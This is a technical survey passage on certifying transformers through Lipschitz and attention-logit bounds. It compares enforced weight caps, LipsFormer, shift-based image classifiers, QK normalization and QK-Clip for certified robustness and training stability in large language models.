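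Other work on certifying transformers through Lipschitz constants has mostly replaced standard attention. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) argues that one has to remove or replace every operation that isn't Lipschitz. *CertViT* (2023) warns that simply forcing down a transformer's Lipschitz constant leaves both its ordinary and certified accuracy very low. According to the survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), no one has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

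A rough estimate shows what QK normalization might change. With unit gains and a head width of 128, the logit is √128 times the cosine of the angle between the query and the key. Suppose each of them can move by a fraction δ of its own length before normalization, and ignore the small constant ε. Each can then turn by an angle of at most arcsin δ, so the cosine changes by at most 2δ:

change in the logit ≤ 2 · √128 · δ ≈ 22.6 · δ

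The logit can move this far in either direction, so its width Δ is at most about 45·δ and stays below 1 until δ reaches 2.2%. For GPT-2's head dimension of 64, the limit would be 3.1%. Ataei's measurements imply that Δ reaches 1 in a typical GPT-2 head when its tokens move by 0.8% or less. On this estimate, normalization could allow movements about four times as large.

The estimate assumes that moving a token by 1% changes the query and key by at most 1%. This may fail because the query matrix discards most of the token vector. For example, if a token vector has 4,096 entries, length 64 and a random direction, and the query matrix has 128 singular values all equal to 1, the query's length is about 11.3. A 1% movement of the token has length 0.64, and if it lies entirely in the directions the matrix keeps, it changes the query by 0.64, or 5.7%. If the same happens to the key, the limit falls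 from 2.2% to 0.39%.

Training could reduce this amplification if the matrix responds most strongly to the directions in which token vectors are already long, or increase it if the query is unusually short. If the learned query and key gains are all 2 instead of 1, the logits move four times as far and the limit falls to a quarter of its value.

The estimate may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every query and key turns in the worst direction. In GPT-2, solving a semidefinite program for each logit gave intervals typically 3.3 times narrower than those from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Running the same calculation on a trained model with QK normalization would test this directly. A first step that needs less computation is to bound the amplification for each head, by multiplying the spectral norm of its query matrix by the length of the token vector and dividing by the length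 of the query.

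## Training whole networks under an enforced bound

The certificates in the last section start from a finished model. A developer can instead limit each layer's Lipschitz constant during training, so that the weights alone give a bound for the whole network.

### How layer bounds combine

If one layer has a Lipschitz constant of 3 and the next has 5, the two together have a constant of at most 15. Transformers also have residual connections, which add a block's output to its input. If the block has a constant of K, the sum has a constant of at most 1 + K. A 12-layer transformer has 24 of these connections, one for each attention or feed-forward block. Even if every block has a constant of 1, the bound for the network is 2^24, or about 17 million.

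Newhouse and colleagues avoid this growth with a weighted average, an idea they take from *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*:

output = (1 − α) · x + α · block(x)

Here x is the block's input and α is one over the number of connections. The constant is now at most 1 − α + α·K, which equals 1 when K is 1, so the bound doesn't grow with depth in that case. If K is larger, the bound still grows with depth.

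| Constant K of every block | Bound after 24 ordinary connections | Bound after 24 weighted averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 million | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^11 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10^48 | 10^17 |

The true constant can be much lower than the bound these rules give. For example, a block that returns −x/2 has a constant of 1/2. Adding its output to x gives x/2, so the connection halves any change in its input. The rule still assigns the connection a constant of 1.5. Over 24 such connections, the rule gives a bound of about 17,000, although the true constant is 2^-24, or about 6 × 10^-8.

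Keeping K at 1 is difficult for attention because its constant depends on the size of the token vectors. With logits divided by the head width, Newhouse and colleagues bound the change in a head's output, per unit of total change in its queries, keys and values, by:

max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖))

In this formula, ‖v‖, ‖q‖ and ‖k‖ are the largest RMS of any token's value, query and key. If the token vectors double in size, the values and queries also double, and the bound can quadruple. Growth in the early layers can therefore make the later layers more sensitive.

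### Capping the weights at every step

Newhouse and colleagues trained language models without layer normalization, QK normalization or a soft cap. Instead, they limited the weights and initial token vectors as described earlier. The maximum norm σ is the largest factor by which any weight matrix may multiply a vector's RMS.

The first model trained this way has 2 million parameters and predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. With a bound below 2, it reached a validation loss of 1.29 and predicted 60% of characters correctly. The public baseline used for comparison has a loss of 1.47, but it was trained with a different optimizer and may not be carefully tuned. The best model had a loss of 1.20 and a bound of about 6. A tight bound therefore seems to reduce performance only slightly for a small model on an easy task.

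The larger experiment trained a model with 145 million parameters on ordinary web text. The baseline came from a public competition to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible, so it was well tuned. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Average factor per connection | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
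| Baseline | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| σ = 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| σ = 8, soft cap on singular values | 10^110 | 38,000 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| σ = 8, hard cap on singular values | 10^105 | 24,000 | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| σ = 8, rescaling the whole matrix | 10^134 | 380,000 | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| σ = 16, rescaling the whole matrix | 10^264 | 10^11 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
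| LipsFormer | 2 × 10^129 | 240,000 | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |

The model with a bound of 10 is much weaker than the baseline. Its validation loss of 5.05 means its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. The model that matched the baseline had a bound of 10^264 and needed four times as much training text. The same design diverged during training when its weights were not capped.

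A bound of 10 also gives a weak certificate when the vocabulary is large, because it limits only the RMS change across all output logits, and nearly all of that change could fall on a few of them. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, as in GPT-2, one logit can change by up to 224 times the RMS. If the predicted token's logit leads by 3, the bound certifies the prediction only while each token vector moves by less than about 0.1% of its size. For the Shakespeare model, which chooses among 65 characters, the same lead certifies movements of about 13%. For the model that matched the baseline, the certified movement is about 10^−266, far below the smallest positive number a 32-bit float can represent.

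The size of the bound also depends on the scale of the output, so a bound is informative only together with the margins between the logits. Dividing all the output logits by 10 divides the bound by 10 but doesn't change the ranking of the tokens or the certified movement. The bound of 10 includes a factor of 8 that Newhouse and colleagues apply to the output logits.

Their calculation contains a small error. They divide the feed-forward block's activation function by 1.1289, its steepest slope, which gives it a constant of 1, but then divide the block's bound by 1.1289 again. Correcting this raises the bound of 10 by roughly 6% and the bound of 2 to at most 2.9, which doesn't change the overall conclusion. The bounds also assume exact arithmetic, while the larger models multiply matrices in 8-bit precision.

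### Is the model really that sensitive?

The bound of 10^264 is the product of 24 factors, one for each connection. Their geometric mean is 10^11, but they vary widely. If every weight matrix has the maximum norm of 16, the rules above give a factor of about 2,700 for the first attention block and about 10^40 for the last. The product of all 24 is then about 10^274, close to the reported bound.

Most of this comes from the possible growth of the token vectors. With these weights, the rules allow the vectors to grow by a factor of 47 in each layer, so their RMS could reach 10^20 by the end of the network. The logit bound rises from 256 in the first layer to about 10^39 in the last. Since this model divides its logits by the head width, QK normalization with unit gains would keep the bound at 1 in every layer, but it would also introduce the steep slope near zero described earlier.

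Newhouse and colleagues argue that their model operates far from this worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. This is good evidence that the bound of 10^20 on the size of the token vectors is extremely loose.

Small activations are weaker evidence about sensitivity, because a function can have small outputs and a steep slope. For example, sin(1000x) never exceeds 1 but has a slope of 1,000 at zero. Even if the token vectors kept an RMS of 1 throughout, multiplying the layers' constants would still give a bound of about 10^53. The comparison with the baseline adds little evidence about sensitivity, because the baseline normalizes its token vectors before each block, so its large activations don't make the block's input large.

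Measuring the slope on real text, or searching for small changes with large effects, would give a lower limit on the true constant. Newhouse and colleagues ran an attack of this kind on two small image classifiers without attention, one with a bound of 15 and the other with a bound of 7,619. Both classified about 45% of images correctly, but the one with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger perturbations. There is no comparable result for their language models.

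### LipsFormer

In LipsFormer, Qi and colleagues instead replaced each part of a vision transformer that they considered non-Lipschitz. LipsFormer uses the cosine attention with normalized values described earlier, and its layer normalization subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They also multiplied each block's output by a learned weight α that starts at a small value such as 0.1 or 0.2, and divided each initial weight matrix by its largest singular value.

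LipsFormer models trained without the usual gradual increase in the learning rate at the start, and one reached 82.7% accuracy on the ImageNet image benchmark. But Qi and colleagues enforce the Lipschitz property only at initialization, though they note that one could restrict the weights throughout training. Because nothing limits the weights once training begins, the designers of a LipsFormer don't choose how large its final bound is.

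Newhouse and colleagues rebuilt LipsFormer as a language model for their comparison. They set ε, the small constant in the normalization, to one millionth, because the zero in the official code would rule out a finite bound. The model reached 30.1% accuracy with a bound of 2 × 10^129. The bound for each attention block is dominated by this term:

2 · N · (N − 1) · τ · ‖W_K‖ / √ε

In this formula, N is the number of tokens and τ, set to 12, is an inverse temperature that multiplies the cosines. Dividing by √ε contributes a factor of 1,000 in each of the 12 attention blocks, or 10^36 in total. The factor 2·N·(N − 1) contributes another 10^54.

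Newhouse and colleagues used 128 for N, describing it as the head dimension, but in the theorem N is the number of tokens. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the bound would be about 10^151. But the theorem is also far looser than necessary, as the earlier comparison of bounds for a single head showed. The 10^129 figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how sensitive LipsFormer is, and its closeness to the bounds for σ = 8 is a coincidence.

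The accuracy comparison also has limits. Newhouse and colleagues trained LipsFormer with their own optimizer, which raised its accuracy from 22.7% to 30.1%, but they copied the settings from their own model. As in the original LipsFormer code, they also randomly skipped half of the residual connections at each training step, which may suit long training on images better than a short run on text.

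### Certified accuracy in image classifiers

Researchers have used Lipschitz bounds for certification mainly in image classification. The standard measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and with a large enough margin to prove that no perturbation within a given radius changes the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* points out that such a certificate takes only a single run of the network, because the margin is already in the output.

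A common radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, measured as Euclidean distance over the whole image. A change of this size, spread evenly over a color image of 32 by 32 pixels, moves each color value by less than one of its 255 steps.

*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) removes attention from a vision transformer to certify it. The network still divides the image into patches, but it passes information between them by shifting some of each patch's features to its neighbors. A shift has no learned parameters and preserves the distance between any two inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The complete networks have constants between 27 and 427. Training also rewards a wide margin between the correct class and the others, because a small constant is of little use if the margins are also small.

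Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) developed this idea further in *LipNeXt*. Every weight matrix in their blocks is orthogonal, so it preserves all lengths, and the blocks have no residual connections. The network's Lipschitz constant is therefore 1 at any depth. They also proved that a convolution applied to one channel preserves all lengths only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

The table compares these networks with CertViT, which uses squared-distance attention, and with LiResNet, a convolutional network. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy at radius 36/255. All results come from training without artificially generated images.

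| Network | How it combines information across the image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | Squared-distance attention | 75.1% / 33.1% | 46.2% / 9.1% | 36.3% / 2.3% |
| LipShiFT | Shifts | 71.8% / 63.2% | 43.3% / 34.1% | 36.2% / 28.1% |
| LiResNet | Convolutions | 81.0% / 69.8% | 53.0% / 40.2% | 40.9% / 26.2% |
| LipNeXt | Shifts | 85.0% / 73.2% | 57.4% / 44.1% | 45.5% / 35.0% |

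CertViT classifies images about as well as LipShiFT but certifies far fewer of them. On Tiny ImageNet, it classifies 36.3% of images correctly but certifies 2.3%. Menon and colleagues explain that the Lipschitz bound for squared-distance attention depends on the size of the input, which makes a tight bound hard to get. The networks also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

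LipShiFT's certified accuracies may be too high. Menon and colleagues multiply the network's computed Lipschitz constant by one minus the dropout rate, the share of activations randomly set to zero during training. Dropout is normally off when a trained network runs, so the true constant could be larger than the one they use unless their software also shrinks the activations then. They found that the highest dropout rate gave the highest certified accuracy, and they attribute this mainly to the adjustment. Their attack results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the certified accuracy, since the network stayed correct on 65.0% of images under attack, slightly more than the 63.2% it certified.

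Shift-based networks can scale to a useful size. With 2 billion parameters, LipNeXt reached 57.0% accuracy on the full ImageNet benchmark and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues considered a transformer but rejected it because attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control".

Other recent work keeps ordinary attention by adding noise before it. *PixelDP*, a method for convolutional networks, adds random noise inside the network and uses the theory of differential privacy to certify the averaged prediction. The certificate requires a limit on how sensitive the layers before the noise are. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) applied the method to vision transformers. Noise placed after an attention block gave no certificate,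 because standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and the network learned to compensate for the noise during training. Noise placed right after the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, worked as the theory predicts. The layers after the noise don't need a Lipschitz bound, so they can use ordinary attention.

A limited literature search found no 2026 follow-up to the work of Newhouse and colleagues that combines a small enforced bound with competitive accuracy in language models. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites their work but is about what such transformers can represent in principle.

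### Penalties that don't enforce a bound

A penalty in the training objective is easier to add than a hard limit, and it leaves the architecture unchanged. But training can still produce a network with a large penalty if this improves the network's predictions enough, so the developer can't set the final bound in advance.

*SpecFormer* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) penalizes the squared spectral norms of every head's query, key and value matrices. In ordinary training, this raised the accuracy of vision transformers under two standard attacks by 2.8 and 2.9 percentage points. The theoretical justification is a local Lipschitz bound that Yudin and colleagues call rather loose. For a head with 1,000 tokens of length 64 and spectral norms of 1, the bound is about 8 trillion, compared with 39,700 for the one in *How Smooth Is Attention?*. The penalty may well improve robustness, but the bound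 is too loose to explain the size of the improvement.

Yudin and colleagues penalize the attention weights instead. For each head, they take the largest value across queries of p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂), their upper limit on the slope of the softmax, and add its logarithm to the training loss. The model can lower this penalty by giving one token nearly all the weight or by making the weights nearly equal. A second version leaves more room for nearly equal weights. They report lower local Lipschitz constants and better robustness. But the penalty depends on the attention weights for training images, and doesn't limit what the softmax does on other inputs.

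*ART* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) bounds how strongly each entry of an attention layer's input can affect each entry of its output, and penalizes the sum of these bounds. The paper tests the method on BERT with attacks that change or replace words in film reviews. One attack, TextFooler, reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 10.3%, but the regularized model's only from 91.9% to 85.3%. A reader could encounter these word changes in a text, unlike small movements of token vectors.

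The strongest of their three attacks reduced the regularized model's accuracy to 72.9%, so a certificate covering every change these attacks can make could apply to at most that share of the reviews. Bouri and colleagues also prove that their bounds limit how far an attention layer's output can move. To certify a prediction, they would still have to carry that limit through the rest of the network, where the layers' constants multiply.

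## What large training runs show about logits and stability

Developers of large models usually limit logits because growing logits can ruin a training run, which may occupy thousands of processors for weeks or months. They rarely do it to certify anything.

### How growing logits break a run

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, describe the usual failure, in which the query and key vectors get longer during training and make the logits grow. The softmax then saturates, giving one token almost all the attention, and training can become unstable.

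Saturation weakens the gradient that could correct it. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens. If their logits differ by 2, the top token gets 88% of the weight, and raising its logit further adds about 0.1 to that weight per unit. If the logits differ by 20, raising it adds only about two billionths per unit. The gradient that reaches the queries and keys is proportional to this slope, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong token gets almost no gradient to shift it.

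Growth also makes later training steps more disruptive. Anson and Aitchison approximate the change in a logit after one training step as

Δs ≈ (q · Δk + Δq · k) / √d_k

where Δq and Δk are the changes that the step makes to the query and the key. A long query magnifies every change in the keys, and a long key magnifies every change in the queries. If both have become ten times as long, the same change in the weights moves the logits ten times as far. A learning rate that was safe early in training can therefore be too high later.

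Three papers from 2023 are the standard references for this problem. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al.) used QK normalization to prevent large logits in ViT-22B. Zhai et al. described how attention can collapse onto very few tokens and proposed σReparam, the weight-rescaling method mentioned earlier. *Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities* (Wortsman et al.) studied the problem in small models and found that QK normalization allows higher learning rates.

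The Muon optimizer has made the problem more pressing. *Musec* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) reports that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used it. Muon sets the singular values of each update to about 1, so if the accumulated gradient has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.01, the weakest direction gets about as large an update as the strongest. Liu, Wang and Luo argue that this contributes to the weights' unstable growth.

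Muon doesn't always cause logits to explode. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that logits stayed stable in a model with 160 million parameters. They also found that Muon does little for the query and key weights. Validation loss after 10,000 steps was 3.586 when they trained those weights with the older optimizer Adam and most of the others with Muon, and 3.565 when they used Muon for the query and key weights too. A developer might therefore avoid some logit growth, with little increase in loss, by not using Muon for these weights, but this experiment can't show whether that works in models large enough for logits to explode.

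Attention can also fail for other reasons. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, deliberately reduced the numerical precision of some attention calculations during training. In one run, the weight updates began to look abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss started rising, so a falling loss is weak evidence that the attention layers are working properly.

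### What current models use

The table shows how several well-known families of open models restrain their logits.

| Models | Practice | Does the practice give a logit bound? |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 | Layerwise QK normalization | Yes |
| Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 | Headwise QK normalization | Yes |
| Gemma 2 | Soft cap | Yes |
| Kimi K2 and Motif 3 | QK-Clip | No |

In *SwiftQK*, Kim and colleagues list the three OLMo models as using the layerwise form. Google moved from a soft cap in Gemma 2 to QK normalization in Gemma 3. Motif 3, from August 2026, is the newest model in the table.

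Moonshot AI reported training Kimi K2 with QK-Clip on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, as Huang and colleagues recount. Motif Technologies also used QK-Clip to train Motif 3, on about 12.5 trillion tokens. These runs show that clipping is compatible with stable training at scale, but not that it was necessary, because runs of this size are too expensive to repeat without it.

QK-Clip needs the largest logit in each head, which fast attention programs don't normally output. Huang and colleagues argue that modifying such a program, or computing the scores a second time, is unacceptable in a large run, but Motif Technologies did modify one. The program already tracks the largest logit for each query to compute the softmax, so the company had it output the largest of these for each head. Motif reports that this added negligible work.

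### Why compressed attention seemed to rule out QK normalization

Kimi K2 and Motif 3 use forms of multi-head latent attention (MLA), the memory-saving design described earlier. Anson and Aitchison, like Liu, Wang and Luo, consider QK normalization unsuitable for MLA.

To see why, let c be the compressed vector of an earlier token and W the matrix that expands it into a key. Leaving out position information and the usual scaling, the logit is:

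q · (W c) = (Wᵀ q) · c

The model can multiply the new query by Wᵀ once and compare the result with every stored vector, so it never has to rebuild the old keys.

QK normalization divides each key by its root mean square, S. Because S is different for every token, a fixed matrix can't do this division. Rebuilding all the earlier keys to calculate S would lose most of the benefit of compression.

The extra number that Han and colleagues store for each token, as described earlier, is the inverse of S. The model can calculate it when the token first arrives, because S doesn't depend on the query. The learned key gains γ_k are the same for every token, so the model can apply them to the query instead. The logit for a normalized query q̂ is then:

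(Wᵀ (γ_k ⊙ q̂)) · c / S

In a test on one layer with the dimensions of DeepSeek-V3, the extra numbers added 2 MB to a 72 MB cache. Generating a token took 1% to 2% longer with texts of 4,000 to 256,000 tokens. A developer who wants a logit bound can therefore keep compressed attention, although Han and colleagues have trained only 400-million-parameter models this way.

### Logits in a finished model

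A model can work well with logits far above the usual clipping thresholds. In *Muon-RT*, Das, Verma and Mishra (2026) measured the largest logit in every head of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model without QK normalization, on 24 prompts. The maximum was the figure of about 4,800 mentioned earlier, and 26 to 28 of the model's 784 heads had logits above 100.

They describe these as attention-sink heads, which send much of their attention to a few tokens, often the first one, regardless of content. With the query and key biases b_q and b_k, which they hold responsible for the large logits, the dot product has four parts:

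(q + b_q) · (k + b_k) = q · k + q · b_k + b_q · k + b_q · b_k

The last part doesn't depend on the text. Rotary embeddings make it depend on the distance between the two tokens, but changing the token vectors can't affect it. If most of the 4,800 comes from this part, it doesn't add to the logit width or make the head harder to certify. If most of it comes from the second or third part, a large bias magnifies every change in the query or key, which makes certification much harder. Measuring the four parts separately would show where the 4,800 comes from.

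The large logits also caused no problems in further training. Das and colleagues fine-tuned the model for up to 252 steps with three optimizers, including Muon, and the overall maximum logit stayed within 1% of its original value. These short runs began from a finished model, so they provide little evidence about the risk when training from scratch.

Clipping at Kimi K2's threshold of 100 would have shrunk the largest logits by a factor of 48. Das and colleagues instead set each head's threshold 10% above the largest logit it produced in the first ten steps. Clipping at these thresholds raised accuracy on a tool-use test from 69.1% to 73.2% when they trained with Muon without momentum, but lowered it from 74.2% to 66.0% when they used their own optimizer.

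Their optimizer uses the difference between the current weights and a running average of past weights. Each clip suddenly changes the current weights, and the resulting difference keeps shrinking the clipped head for over 200 more steps. QK-Clip can therefore interfere with other parts of a training recipe, even when the logits aren't growing.

### When a few heads escape layerwise normalization

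QK normalization doesn't always stop logits from growing. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) describes a language model with 8.9 billion parameters based on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The team kept OLMo 3's layerwise normalization and trained most of the weights with Muon. The logits continued to grow, a few heads developed unusually long queries and keys, and the size of the gradient eventually spiked.

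To find the cause, the team trained the standard OLMo 3 design with Muon and with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The standard design also became unstable with Muon, so the new architecture wasn't the cause. Switching to headwise normalization and keeping all other settings the same stopped the growth in both the logits and the lengths of the normalized queries and keys.

According to the team, Muon links the heads by updating their combined query or key weights as one matrix, while layerwise normalization limits only the combined length of their query or key vectors. A few heads can then take a growing share of that length. The layerwise logit bound is so loose (362 for a model with these dimensions and unit gains) because it has to allow for this concentration, and here ordinary training moved toward it. Larger learned gains in the outlier heads may also have contributed.

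The growth didn't prevent useful training. The team kept layerwise normalization in its main run to allow a fair comparison with OLMo 3. The run covered 5.73 trillion tokens, and this stage ended with a loss 0.091 lower than OLMo 3's on the same data.

### Comparing the remedies

Anson and Aitchison directly compared several ways of controlling logits. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters, based on Qwen 3, for 5,000 steps each, or roughly 1 billion tokens. All runs used Muon. They tested ordinary multi-head attention and MLA at base learning rates of 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03.

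One group of models used QK normalization, and another used QK-Clip with a threshold of 30 or 100. A third trained the query and key weights at a different learning rate from the other weights, with a fixed ratio between the two rates. The last group used the method described earlier, which adjusts these learning rates to the size of the weights.

At the lowest learning rate, all the methods performed about equally well. Higher rates gave much better models, so it matters which methods remain stable at those rates. Without any of these methods, an MLA model trained at a rate of 0.003 still had a loss above 4.5 after 1,500 steps, and Anson and Aitchison stopped the run.

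| Method | Stable at a rate of 0.03? | Validation loss | Logit bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK normalization | Yes | Lowest overall | Yes |
| Learning rates adjusted to weight size | Yes | Slightly higher than QK normalization with ordinary attention | No |
| Fixed lower learning rates | Yes | Higher than with adjusted rates | No |
| QK-Clip | No | Worse than the best methods at 0.003, especially with MLA | No |

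Training was also about 10% faster with adjusted learning rates than with QK normalization, because it required fewer operations. In the one head that Anson and Aitchison tracked, both methods kept the largest logit under control, although only QK normalization guarantees a limit. Their runs were very short for models of this size and used only one dataset and one basic model design.

Han and colleagues ran a longer comparison, training MLA models with 400 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. QK normalization gave a lower loss than QK-Clip throughout training and a higher average accuracy on eight tasks (46.3% versus 44.8%). The largest logit fluctuated around the threshold of 100 with QK-Clip but stayed lower with QK normalization, where it rose slowly and then leveled off. Han and colleagues attribute the rise to the learned gains.

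They also stress-tested both methods at a learning rate ten times higher. The QK-Clip run failed after 884 steps, while the run with QK normalization kept improving. QK-Clip acts only after a logit has passed the threshold. At a very high learning rate, a single step can push logits far beyond it, which may explain the failures in both studies.

The evidence favors QK normalization when the learning rate is high, but Kimi K2 and Motif 3 show that QK-Clip can work over trillions of training tokens in a well-tuned recipe. None of the published comparisons covered here tests both methods at that scale.

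Another option is to change the optimizer. In *Musec*, Liu and colleagues reduce only the singular values of an update that exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the singular values of 10, 1 and 0.01 in the earlier example become 1, 1 and 0.01, so the weakest direction no longer gets a large update. In small language models, a fast approximation remained stable at learning rates where other versions of Muon diverged, and it performed about as well as they did at well-tuned rates.

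Liu and colleagues also object that a soft cap doesn't prevent the underlying dot products from growing. With a cap of 50 and an original logit of 200, the slope of the capping function is only 0.0013, so very little of the gradient reaches the query and key to correct them. A soft cap gives a certifier a firm bound on the logits, but it may not fix the original training problem.

### Stable weights and certifiable weights

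Training stability depends on how logits behave on ordinary text as the weights change. A certificate has to hold for the worst input in a set, with the weights fixed, and that input may look nothing like ordinary text. A method can therefore stabilize training without helping with certification.

Adjusted learning rates, for example, can keep training stable while the certificate for a head gets much weaker. Suppose the spectral norms of the head's query and key matrices both grow by a factor of ten. The method cuts both learning rates by the same factor, so the most that one training step can move a logit stays about the same. But the bound on how far a logit moves when a token vector changes depends on the product of the two norms, so it becomes 100 times larger.

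QK-Clip and *Musec* don't provide a logit bound either. Restraining the logits isn't always necessary for stability, since Tao and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with standard attention, and the largest reached almost the same loss as its counterpart with QK normalization.

A logit bound doesn't guarantee stability. When the Intern-NCP Team used layerwise normalization, it bounded the logits at 362, leaving aside the effect of the gains, but that bound was loose enough for a few heads to dominate.

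The largest logits researchers have measured can't replace a bound, because they cover only the inputs tested. Das and colleagues took their maximum from 24 prompts, and Anson and Aitchison recorded theirs on a small reserved part of their data.

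## How sharply attention can focus when its logits are bounded

Bounding the logits also limits how much attention a head can give to a single token. This limit follows from the softmax formula, so training can loosen it only by raising the logit bound.

### The largest possible weight

Suppose a query sees n keys and its logit spread is R. The top key gets the most weight when every other logit lies R below it. Each of the other n − 1 keys then counts e^(−R) times as much as the top one, so:

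top weight ≤ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−R))

To put 90% of its attention on one of n keys, a head needs a logit spread R of at least ln(9·(n − 1)). That minimum is 9.1 for 1,000 keys and 14.0 for 131,072, and it rises by about 0.7 each time the number of keys doubles.

The earlier guarantee for a dominant token uses the same formula, with the top logit's lead over the others in place of R. *SSA* (2025) uses it to explain why attention can collapse onto one irrelevant token when an unfamiliar input produces very large logits. A tight logit bound prevents this collapse but also prevents useful focus.

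The table gives the largest possible top weight for three spreads.

| Keys | R = 2 | R = 11.3 | R = 22.6 | Spread needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 98.8% | over 99.99% | 9.1 |
| 8,192 | 0.09% | 91% | over 99.99% | 11.2 |
| 131,072 | 0.006% | 38% | over 99.99% | 14.0 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.0007% | 7% | 99.98% | 16.1 |

If a head divides the dot product by the head width and its queries and keys have an RMS of at most 1, its logits have a spread of at most 2. Among 1,000 keys, the top one then gets at most 0.7% of the attention and the top ten together get at most 7%, so the head can average over many tokens but can't pick one out.

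QK normalization with unit gains and a head width of 128 lets logits differ by up to 22.6. This hardly restricts the head, since one key among about 750 million could still get 90% of the attention.

The spread reaches 22.6, however, only if the top key points in the same direction as the query and all the others point in exactly the opposite direction. If the other keys are orthogonal to the query, their logits are zero and the spread is only 11.3. The top key's weight is then about 91% with 8,192 keys and about 38% with 131,072.

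The orthogonal case is close to the best a head can do if it must be able to single out any of its keys. Suppose each of the n keys has a query meant to select it. Averaged over these queries, the cosine with the intended key can exceed the cosine with the other keys by at most n/(n − 1), which is almost 1 for large n, because the keys can't all point away from each other's queries. So with unit gains, at least one of the 131,072 keys can never get more than about 38% of the attention.

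With random keys, attention is slightly less focused, and the 91% and 38% fall to about 86% and 28%. Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2026), in *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, point out that random vectors with many entries are nearly orthogonal, so their cosines are close to zero. Some distractors still have positive cosines with the query by chance, and because the softmax is exponential, they raise the distractors' total weight more than those with negative cosines lower it.

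### Trained gains

All of these figures depend on the gains, which training adjusts. If the query and key gains are all 1.12 instead of 1, every logit grows by a quarter, and the limit for orthogonal distractors at 131,072 keys rises from 38% to about 92%.

Liao and Liang (2026) saw gains move much further than that in *Shortcut Before Circuit*. They trained small models with headwise QK normalization to find the latest value assigned to an item in synthetic documents of up to 224 tokens. To put 90% of its attention on one of 224 tokens, a head needs that token's logit to exceed the others by 7.6, if the others are equal. With a head width of 64 and gains of 1, the logit bound is 8, so the query's cosine with the right key has to exceed its cosine with the other keys by 0.95. Gains of 2 raise the bound to 32 and reduce the required difference to 0.24.

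In four runs that started with gains of 1, training raised the bound from 8 to between 20.5 and 36.9. Two of these runs had not learned to retrieve the value after 16,000 steps, while runs on the same task that started with gains of 2 learned it by step 5,000. Liao and Liang found evidence that the tight initial bound didn't cause the failures. One of the failed runs ended with the highest bound, and the two successful runs had learned an easier version of the task by step 1,000, when their gains couldn't have moved far. The starting gain clearly mattered, but they don't know why.

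Many heads in large models also seem to stay well below full focus. At Gemma 2B's average spread of 5.7, a head can give any one of 4,000 tokens at most 7% of its attention. The widest spread in the model was 14.8, which allows over 99%, so different heads probably do different kinds of work.

### What happens on longer inputs

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) shows that if a transformer's weights are fixed and all its attention logits stay between −A and A, no token can get more than e^(2A)/(n − 1) of the attention. Changing one input symbol therefore has little direct effect on the other positions, and Hahn showed layer by layer that its effect on the final prediction shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

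This is a problem for tasks in which a single symbol can change the answer, such as deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Hahn proved that a transformer's predictions on this task approach chance as the strings get longer.

The result is about very long inputs, as Hahn notes, and how long depends heavily on A. With A = 1, the limit on one token's weight is below 1% at 1,000 tokens. With A = 11.3, e^(2A) is 6.7 billion, so the limit is too loose to matter in practice at any length in current use.

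The same limit helps with certification. If one head has a fixed query and one of the other tokens is replaced with any token at all, the head's output can change by at most the largest possible weight times the full range of the values. With a spread of at most 2 and 1,000 keys, that is 0.7% of the range. Most of the certificates described so far cover only tiny movements of the token vectors, but this one covers real edits to a text, at least for one head. It holds only because no single word can strongly affect the head's output, though some words, such as "not", probably should.

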